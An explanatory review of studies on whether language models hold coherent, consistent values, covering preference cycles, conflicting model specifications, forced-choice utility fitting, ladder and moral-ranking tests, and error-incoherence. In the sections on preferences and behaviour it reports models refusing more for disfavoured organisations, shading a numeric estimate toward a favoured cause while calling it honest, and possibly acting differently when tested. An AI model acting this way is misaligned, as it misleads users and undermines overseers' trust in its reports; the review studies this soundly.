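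It is less clear how often such cycles occur in practice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three raters draw their rankings from a certain family of probability distributions. In the simplest case, three raters who rank three answers at random produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time. A hundred answers contain 161,700 groups of three, so some group is very likely to form a cycle. But real raters don't rank at random, and a cycle among three bad answers does little harm if everyone agrees on the best one.

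Pairwise comparisons also can't show where a cycle came from. Three groups with firm but conflicting rankings can produce the same percentages as one group whose members all lean towards X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that researchers can't identify hidden groups of raters from pairs alone and need rankings of at least three answers.

### Written principles that conflict

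AI companies also train models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These could make a model more consistent by telling it how to settle conflicts, but the principles may conflict with each other. For example, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. A model may be unable to do both when a request has a legitimate use and a dangerous one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that raters and training algorithms then have to settle the conflict.

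In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, AI models wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, plus two versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs.

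After filtering, the researchers had over 410,000 requests, and they analysed a varied subset of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another AI model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests (about 73%), and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 (about 23%). The requests were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

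Claude and Grok could give opposite answers while each has a coherent ranking, so disagreement between models doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent. The five OpenAI models in the study are more informative because they share a written specification. All five broke it on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. The higher rate suggests that some of these requests had no answer the specification clearly allowed. However, the three AI judges that decided what counted as a violation agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently.

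A developer can't easily recover the missing priorities from ratings. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI models each inferred a list of principles from the same human comparisons. The lists predicted new comparisons with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy but differed substantially in content. A model trained on ratings that fit two sets of principles could learn either set, or some of each.

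Later audits check more closely whether a model follows its own developer's document. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's specification into 197, then puts models under pressure over long conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite released by OpenAI itself. *SpecEval* tests whether a company's model satisfies the company's guidelines, as judged by another of the company's models. A model could pass a separate test on each of 205 rules and still settle conflicts between them inconsistently, because separate tests don't cover the 20,910 pairs the rules form.

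Two studies test consistency within a model more directly. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives models the same moral situation described in different ways and reports contradictions in up to 78% of cases. However, some of the descriptions reflected different ethical stances, which a model might reasonably take as a cue about what the user wants. *VALCON* (2026) compares what a model writes with how it judges such writing. Several models were almost perfectly consistent on clear principles but much less so on contested ones. In a sample of the mismatches, the researchers traced 82% to the model failing to write what the task called for and 15% to a reversal in its judgement. Much of what looks like conflicting values may therefore be poor execution.

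### Why passing a test isn't enough

Such tests cover a small part of what a model may face. The stress test used 150,000 pairs, less than 3% of the 5.5 million possible among 3,307 values. Testing for cycles requires groups of three values, of which there are about 6 billion, and each group can come up in any number of settings. *VALCON* warns that tests with too many clear cases make models look more reliable than they are.

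Random sampling helps estimate how often a model is inconsistent if the sample resembles actual use. If a model shows no inconsistency in 10,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of inconsistency is below about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million decisions could still include up to about 30,000 inconsistencies. The estimate fails if people start using the model for something new, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

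Training doesn't necessarily make the untested answers consistent, because developers usually grade each answer separately and add up the grades. Suppose raters split evenly between Fast and Medium for a delivery. A model that always recommends Medium gets the same average grade as one that picks between them at random, so training doesn't favour the consistent model. Developers would have to add a reward for giving matching answers to equivalent questions.

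When questions have a correct answer, training for accuracy also limits inconsistency. If a model answers each of two equivalent questions correctly 95% of the time, its answers can conflict at most 10% of the time, even if nobody rewarded agreement. Training can also produce consistency within a long task if the reward depends on the total. A robot graded on the time and energy it used over a whole day would score lower for its wasteful mix of Fast and Slow trips, whatever weights its developers gave to time and energy. Training on long tasks may therefore remove the kind of waste Grace describes but still leave the model with different priorities in tasks that its developers grade separately.

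### What to measure during training

Researchers could test the two accounts by saving copies of a model throughout training and giving each copy the same trade-offs. For example, they could have each copy plan deliveries of books, meals and clothes, then estimate how many extra watt-hours it would use to save a minute in each case. Hot food might justify a higher rate, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of delivery should have different rates.

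They should also repeat every question many times, to separate random variation from real differences between settings. Suppose an early copy gives rates that vary between 1 and 6 in every setting. If Ngo is right, the rates in later copies should move towards a common value wherever the settings don't differ in a way that matters. If training mainly teaches separate habits, each rate should settle at a different value, perhaps 2 for books and 5 for clothes. In both cases the answers would become more repeatable, so a test that only repeated the same question would miss the difference.

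Researchers could also measure how well a few broad values predict the model's choices in settings absent from its training. They could fit one set of weights on those values to its choices in half of the settings, then use it to predict its choices in the rest. On Ngo's account, the predictions should improve as training continues, perhaps suddenly, as in grokking. If the model is collecting exceptions, each setting will need its own weights. Value concretisation would make the model's choices more predictable in familiar settings and less predictable in unfamiliar ones.

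To find what causes any change in consistency, researchers could train some copies of a model on feedback from a single group of raters and others on feedback from three groups that disagree. They could also compare grading each decision with grading only the whole task. They should test each copy on factual questions too, because a more skilful model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. If a model's factual answers become consistent across settings but the rates at which it trades one value for another still differ, training has made it more accurate without making its values more consistent.

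## What forced-choice tests show about language models

The best-known evidence about language models' preferences comes from finished models, not from copies saved during training. Researchers usually collect it with a *forced-choice test*, which repeatedly makes a model pick one of two stated outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used such a test to argue that language models have coherent preferences and that more capable models have more coherent ones. Of three studies from 2026, one found nearly perfect transitivity and two found much less order.

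### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

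They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one comparison to the next around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the chance that the language model picks x is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will pick x 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it predicts 50%.

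The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers used 8,965 of them to fit an average utility and a variance for each outcome, then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back. In 92.0% of the held-back pairs, GPT-4o usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. A single ranking therefore predicts most of GPT-4o's answers.

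The researchers tested 23 models, released mostly in 2023 and 2024. Held-out accuracy correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Preference cycles became rarer as scores rose, and the paper reports a rate below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o doesn't seem to be one of these, since the paper gives its rate as a logarithm of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average utility of its prizes.

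These results are good evidence that the models' answers are not arbitrary. But the held-out pairs were random, so many of them compared a small gift with a global disaster. A model could get such pairs right with only a rough sense of good and bad news. The researchers chose pairs with similar utilities for part of the fitting, but not for the final test.

One of their results is evidence against consistency. They had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later. The choices of more capable models came closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of money *t* months away is divided by 1 + *kt* for some constant *k*. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its plans. If *k* is 0.1, $1,500 in ten months is worth $750 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 months, the $1,500 is worth $300 today and the $1,000 is worth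 $250, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Once the 30 months have passed, it faces the original choice and takes the $1,000 instead. The experiment always offered one payment immediately, so it didn't test whether the models would reverse their plans.

The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates that a model might not endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, but when asked directly, the model may answer that it does not rank people by country. A good fit to the forced choices does not show whether those choices agree with the model's direct answers.

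### When a model always answers "A"

GPT-4o sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome was listed first, as it did when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They average the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. This made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

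The improvement supports their reading, because it suggests that position matters most when two outcomes have similar utilities. But always answering "A" could also indicate a preference gap. The small-improvement test would distinguish a gap from similar utilities. GPT-4o has a gap if it prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but still answers "A" when choosing between $3,100 and the car, in either order.

Averaging over both orders of the options also hides an inconsistency that matters in practice. A person who asks the model for advice normally presents the options in one order, and would have received different advice if they had used the other.

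### Strengthening one side of a choice

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from the earlier study. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write six variants of each outcome, three worse and three better, by changing one feature. Together with the original, these form a *ladder* of seven steps. They kept the 100 ladders that passed a human check and whose intended order a second model, GPT-5.5, could recover.

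The researchers compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements about other things. They asked about each pair 20 times and averaged the results over both orders. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one statement as the outcome improved. A curve passes if it never falls. For example, a curve with win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 48%.

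The researchers tested six models with and without *reasoning*, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The table also shows how many curves had a statistically detectable trend.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Detectable trend, off | Detectable trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
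| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The models understood the ladders. GPT-5.4, answering without reasoning, picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 99.0% of the time. Its failures appeared only when it compared the steps with something else.

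Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, helped Nemotron and Opus only slightly, and made GLM worse. Some of the improvement may come from flat curves. A model that chooses the same side at all seven steps passes, and in all six models, fewer curves showed a trend with reasoning. For Opus with reasoning, 80.1% of curves never fell but only 58.0% had a detectable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A flat curve can be sensible, since no improvement to a coffee mug should make it preferable to a cure for cancer, but it doesn't show that the model responds consistently to improvements.

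An agent can also fail the test without making a mistake. If it has a preference gap between a statement and all seven steps, and picks at random each time, its win rates will scatter around 50% and will almost always drop between one step and the next at least once. Random picking is probably not the main explanation here, because Ajayi and colleagues report that in most comparisons the models chose the same side nearly every time. A more likely problem is that some neighbouring steps differ too little for a model to tell them apart when it compares each with something unrelated.

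The researchers also suggest that models are least consistent on subjects where their training data conflict. When models answered without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68% for ladders about life and species, but only 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. This would fit the idea that models learn the conflicts in their training data. But the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few badly written ladders could have produced the difference.

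### How a good fit can hide a failed ladder

Suppose a ladder describes a city's air, from filthy at step 1 to spotless at step 7, and the comparison statement is "The city opens a new library". When the model compares two steps, it always prefers the cleaner air. It chooses between each step and the library as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | Library | Library | Library | Air | Library | Air | Air |

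The seven steps and the library form 28 pairs. If we rank the steps in order and put the library between steps 3 and 4, the ranking matches 27 of the 28 choices, or 96%. In the only cycle, the model chooses step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the library, and the library over step 5. That is one of 56 groups of three, or about 2%. By the measures in *Utility Engineering*, this model is highly consistent, but its curve falls at step 5, so it fails the ladder test.

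If the model made one such mistake against each of 30 statements, all 30 curves would fail, but the ranking would still predict six of every seven choices between a step and a statement. A test that draws outcomes at random from a varied list would rarely find these mistakes, because it would rarely draw two versions of the same outcome and a third outcome close to both.

Ajayi and colleagues found a real case in GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text. A simple formula based on the step and the comparison statement predicted the model's held-out choices fairly well, and the step number contributed detectably in 99% of ladders. However, 89.9% of the model's curves fell at some point.

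The base model may not be far less consistent than the fully trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid, because their preferences were measured differently. The researchers calculated the base model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, but asked the other models to answer. Probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a fall from 50.1% to 50.0% could make a curve fail. Such a small change wouldn't show up if a model gave its most likely answer every time. The base model's curves were very close to steadily rising or falling ones, with an average fit of 0.964 out of 1, so most of its failures probably came from small changes.

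### Moral trade-offs and the effect of averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong broke one of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity), which form 21 pairs. They used six sets of stories, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each set in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

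They turned reasoning off and read the probability each model gave to answering "1" or "2". This avoids asking repeatedly, but it measures only the model's immediate answer. They then applied three criteria to each set.

- *A single ranking*: some ranking of the seven principles agrees with the side the model favours in every pair. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- *A decisive ranking*: the model also gives the higher-ranked side at least 90% in every pair. This held in 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
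- *A mixture of rankings*: the probabilities are those of an agent that draws a ranking at random before each answer. This held in 13 sets.

The single-ranking and mixture criteria each allow some patterns that the other forbids. If a model always judges X worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, then every ranking in the mixture must also have X as worse than Z, so the model must always judge X worse than Z. If it does so only half the time, its choices still fit a single ranking but not a mixture.

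The 36 sets are far more than chance would produce. Random choices in all 21 pairs would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. But reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. Only two cases gave the same full ranking in both orders, and the other two gave the same cycle.

Some of the 26 changes were slight. In the most severe set of stories, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, but Grok's ranking almost completely reversed. In one order, Grok ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst, and an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. In the other order, the two swapped places.

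A model can even pass the transitivity test by ignoring the stories. Suppose the tester works from a fixed list of wrongs and always presents the earlier one first. A model that always answers "1" will then appear to rank the wrongs in list order, with no cycles. Reversing each pair reverses the ranking. Grok's result is close to what this position bias would produce. It is also hard to explain as indifference, since few people would think the ambassador's joke and the husband's behaviour are about equally wrong.

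When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. But none of Gemini's 12 sets fitted a mixture separately. Averaging can create an order in this way, as an example with three options, X, Y and Z, shows.

| | Chance of X over Y | Chance of Y over Z | Chance of X over Z | Pattern |
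|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 20% | Cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Opposite cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 55% | X, then Y, then Z |

No ranking fits either set, but one fits the average. The reverse can also happen, where two sets that each fit a single ranking produce a cycle when averaged. If each set fits a mixture of rankings, the average does too, because averaging two such mixtures gives another mixture of rankings.

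For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking matched none of its separate rankings. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that its averaged ranking is identical to its ranking for the fourth set of stories, in both orders. For GPT-5.2, averaging therefore at least partly summarised a ranking already present in the separate results.

The ranking the models seem to share may also come from the stories. In every set, people had rated the breach of physical care as more serious than the breach of loyalty. A model with no view about the principles could rank the same ones first and last just by judging how serious each story was.

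### Portfolios described by two numbers

Models look much more consistent when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They again turned reasoning off and averaged over both orders of the options to remove the effect of position.

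One test of transitivity used groups of three portfolios in which two of a model's choices implied the third. For eleven of the twelve models, the third choice matched the implied one between 95.7% and 100% of the time. The paper's text gives this range for all twelve, but its table shows 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Every model also always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk when there was one.

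A formula with one number for risk aversion explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the preferences of the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read. This is what we would expect from an agent that scores each option by a fixed rule. The result shows that language models can apply such a rule consistently when the relevant features are explicit and few, but not whether they have a rule for comparing a pay rise with a friend's illness.

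Even here, the models responded to irrelevant features. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models nearly always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm, because the portfolios are the same. But the bias can also determine which of two slightly different portfolios a model picks, and those small differences could add up over a long series of trades.

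Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On the researchers' scale, a score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.5 means the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed by a factor of three. The models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. Such a change doesn't always reverse a choice, but it can when the two portfolios are nearly tied.

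### Why the results differ

The four studies ask different things of a model.

| Study | Options | Averaged over | Reasoning | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Varied outcomes | Both orders | No | One ranking predicts most choices |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better and worse versions of one outcome | Both orders | Off and on | No fall over seven steps |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral wrongs | Nothing, then all 12 sets | Off | One ranking fits all 21 choices |
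| Buchanan and Foster | Return and risk | Both orders | Off | No cycle among three choices |

What a test requires makes a large difference to the score, even if the model is equally consistent. Suppose a model has a firm ranking but has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong option in each pair, independently of its other choices. It will avoid a cycle among three options about 95% of the time. If it should switch from one side to the other halfway up a seven-step ladder, its choices will switch only once about 78% of the time. Its choices among seven options will fit a single ranking only about 47% of the time. So a high score for money on one test and a low score for morality on another don't show that the model's preferences about money are more consistent.

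Real errors are not independent, however, and the order reversals show that some are systematic. Averaging over both orders reduces these errors and helps show what a model would choose if position had no effect. The unaveraged results describe its behaviour on a particular occasion. A model could have a stable ranking after averaging and still give unreliable moral advice.

In all four studies, models choose between descriptions, so the results do not show whether the same preferences guide what a model does when it carries out a task.

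### Whether coherence grows with capability

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of curves without reasoning, more than GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning. They suggest that *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model the more consistent of the two. If so, a model's size is a poor guide to how training affects its coherence.

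Both this finding and the earlier trend could be right, because coherence might rise steeply among weak models and then level off. Mazeika and colleagues compared models whose MMLU scores ran from roughly 50% to 90%, including some that could barely follow the questions, while most of the models in the ladder study are recent and fairly capable. Researchers could check this explanation by running the ladder test on all 23 models from the earlier study, one of which, Llama 3.1 8B, has already been tested. If the pass rate rises with MMLU scores among the older models but not among the recent ones, the trend has levelled off. If it doesn't rise among the older models either, the original result depends on how *Utility Engineering* measured coherence.

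To test whether capability causes any increase, researchers would need several sizes of model that a developer trained on the same data without distillation, and they would have to collect and score every model's answers in the same way. They should choose comparison statements that each model ranks between the bottom and the top of the ladder, so that a flat curve counts as a failure. They should also report how far each curve falls, since a drop from 90% to 10% is much more serious than one from 51% to 49%.

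As a factual control, researchers could ask the models which of two cities has more people, using seven cities of increasing size in place of the seven outcomes. The results would be evidence of more consistent values only if mistakes about values fell faster than mistakes about cities.

Researchers should also vary how long each model can reason. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 58.2% of curves and the full GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%, whereas without it they were 16 percentage points apart. If reasoning generally closes the gaps between model sizes, the computation a model uses for each decision matters more for its consistency than its size does.

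## Do models' actions follow consistent goals?

People who use a language model as an agent care more about what it does when it writes a report, repairs a program or sends a payment than about which of two descriptions it picks in a forced-choice test. If its choices in the test come from a goal, the same goal should affect its work. Some researchers measure a model's preferences and then check whether it does better work when the result is an outcome it ranks highly. Others give a model the same task many times and check whether it repeats the same mistake or makes different ones.

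### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose between outcomes in four categories. Three were about saving lives (of followers of different religions, people from different countries, or animals of different species), and the fourth was about political policies. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, as *Utility Engineering* did. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. A good fit is the usual evidence that models have coherent preferences, though it can hide mistakes, as the ladder test showed.

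The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

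If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't improve their writing or the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made other changes to the prompts.

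| Comparison | Share won by the first version | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | Quality fell overall |

A plain request for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not change the result, and neither did larger gaps in utility between the two outcomes.

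A subtler objection is that a model could write equally good texts for high- and low-ranked outcomes because its goals include every life-saving outcome and writing well takes it little effort. Both texts should then be better than one written with nothing at stake, but Zhou and Ackerman found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives brought no improvement over a competition with no stated outcome. The models weren't already at their limit, because the plea for effort still improved their work.

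For these models and tasks, the fitted utilities do not describe a general objective that the models pursue by any available means. The result doesn't rule out a small effect, since the confidence interval reaches 53.6%. It also doesn't show why the promises failed. The models may doubt that the sponsor exists, or training may have taught them to give every user similar work whatever the stakes. Disbelief is a less convincing explanation because harmful outcomes made the writing worse under the same kind of promise, though models may simply have learned to react to harmful content. Zhou and Ackerman measured only writing quality and, because of the expense, did not test the most advanced models.

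### Where preferences do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a closer connection between models' stated preferences and some kinds of behaviour. They tested five unnamed models on 72 organisations and causes that might receive donations. They first asked each model which it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, then asked in separate conversations which of the two a user should donate to.

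The two sets of answers gave almost the same ranking, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). This is weaker evidence of a goal than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions.

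Refusals are more informative. Models often declined to give donation advice about a pair of organisations, so the researchers kept asking and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the pair included organisations they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user asking about such an organisation would get less help and might not know why.

The effect on the quality of work was much smaller. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular organisation. Two models answered slightly more accurately for organisations they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred organisations to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect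 when models worked as agents on research questions and computer-security puzzles, but they compared only ten organisations per model in these tests and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found larger effects with other tasks. In one, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and says that an estimate on one side of a threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause and an estimate on the other side a donation to a bad one. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one attempt, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised its figure in steps to 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimate as honest.

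Betley and colleagues also measured persistence. They told models to use a tool to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient. The tool always returned an error, and they counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more times for recipients they had separately rated as more likeable. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and used fewer than twenty recipients, but it is a counterexample to the idea that models' preferences never affect their effort.

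The difference may be because a preference has more influence when a model can act on it in one easy step. The model can help a good cause just by raising or lowering an estimate, or persist with a payment by pressing the same button again. Writing a better grant abstract requires many small improvements, and nothing in the task connects them to the promised outcome. The kind of outcome may also matter, since the giraffe bet sets a good cause against a bad one, while most of Zhou and Ackerman's pairs set one good outcome against another.

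How researchers measure preferences also affects the answer. *Mind the Gap* argues that forcing a choice between two options mixes a model's genuine preferences with other influences. If so, forced choices may have partly produced some of the rankings that failed to predict behaviour.

### The "hot mess" view

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the *hot mess* theory. On this view, a very capable AI system will usually fail by taking actions that serve no consistent goal, rather than by steadily pursuing the wrong one. Yudkowsky instead expects strong optimisation to remove the inconsistencies that people could notice.

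Sohl-Dickstein's first evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. But these judgements were subjective, and an entity with many goals, such as a large company, may look less coherent than one with a single simple goal, such as a thermostat, even if it pursues all of its goals well.

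Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the idea directly. Sohl-Dickstein was a member of the team. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

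Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The score runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its average answer is correct and all its error comes from variation. For a whole test, the researchers add up the variance across all questions and divide by the total error.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each attempt as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error of an attempt is its squared distance from the correct answer, which is 0 if the model picks A and 2 if it picks anything else.

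| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% A, 70% B | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 40% A, 20% each for B, C and D | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the third row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the correct one is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.48, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. The paper's main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version, but the researchers report the same general pattern with squared distances.

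The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence in the table even though it is right nine times out of ten, because the measure describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, regardless of how many it makes.

### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included answering difficult science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairing real software faults (SWE-bench). The team also asked the models about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

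In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. On the science questions, the rise was almost the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, even though the larger ones were more accurate. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which automatic checks each repair passed. When a model took more actions, its failed repairs differed more between attempts.

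Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore took a model's attempts at the same question and split them at the median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Two groups of attempts can have the same accuracy but different error-incoherence. Suppose a model picks the correct answer, A, 60% of the time in both short and long attempts. In short attempts, it picks B the other 40% of the time. In long attempts, it picks B 20% of the time, and C and D 10% each. Error-incoherence is 60% for the short attempts and about 73% for the long ones.

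But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them think for longer on every attempt, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So more reasoning seems to have mixed effects on how consistent errors are.

The two findings compare different things. The experimenter sets the budget, and it applies to easy and troublesome attempts alike. When an attempt runs long under a fixed budget, the cause is probably something in that attempt, such as a false start or a failed calculation. Similarly, giving a whole class an extra hour in an exam may improve the students' answers, even if the students who use the most time are often those who got lost. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps models go back and correct mistakes. They can't confirm this for the commercial models, because the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

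### Larger models and combined answers

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues ranked general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

Both trends can occur while larger models make fewer mistakes everywhere. The figures below are illustrative.

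| Questions | Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Easy | Large | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 29% |
| Hard | Small | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Hard | Large | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 60% |

Squared bias halves on both easy and hard questions. Variance falls even faster than that on easy questions, but more slowly on hard ones, where it makes up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers found this pattern in the Qwen3 models.

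Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that these networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. The largest network had only about 5 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about commercial models, which are thousands of times larger.

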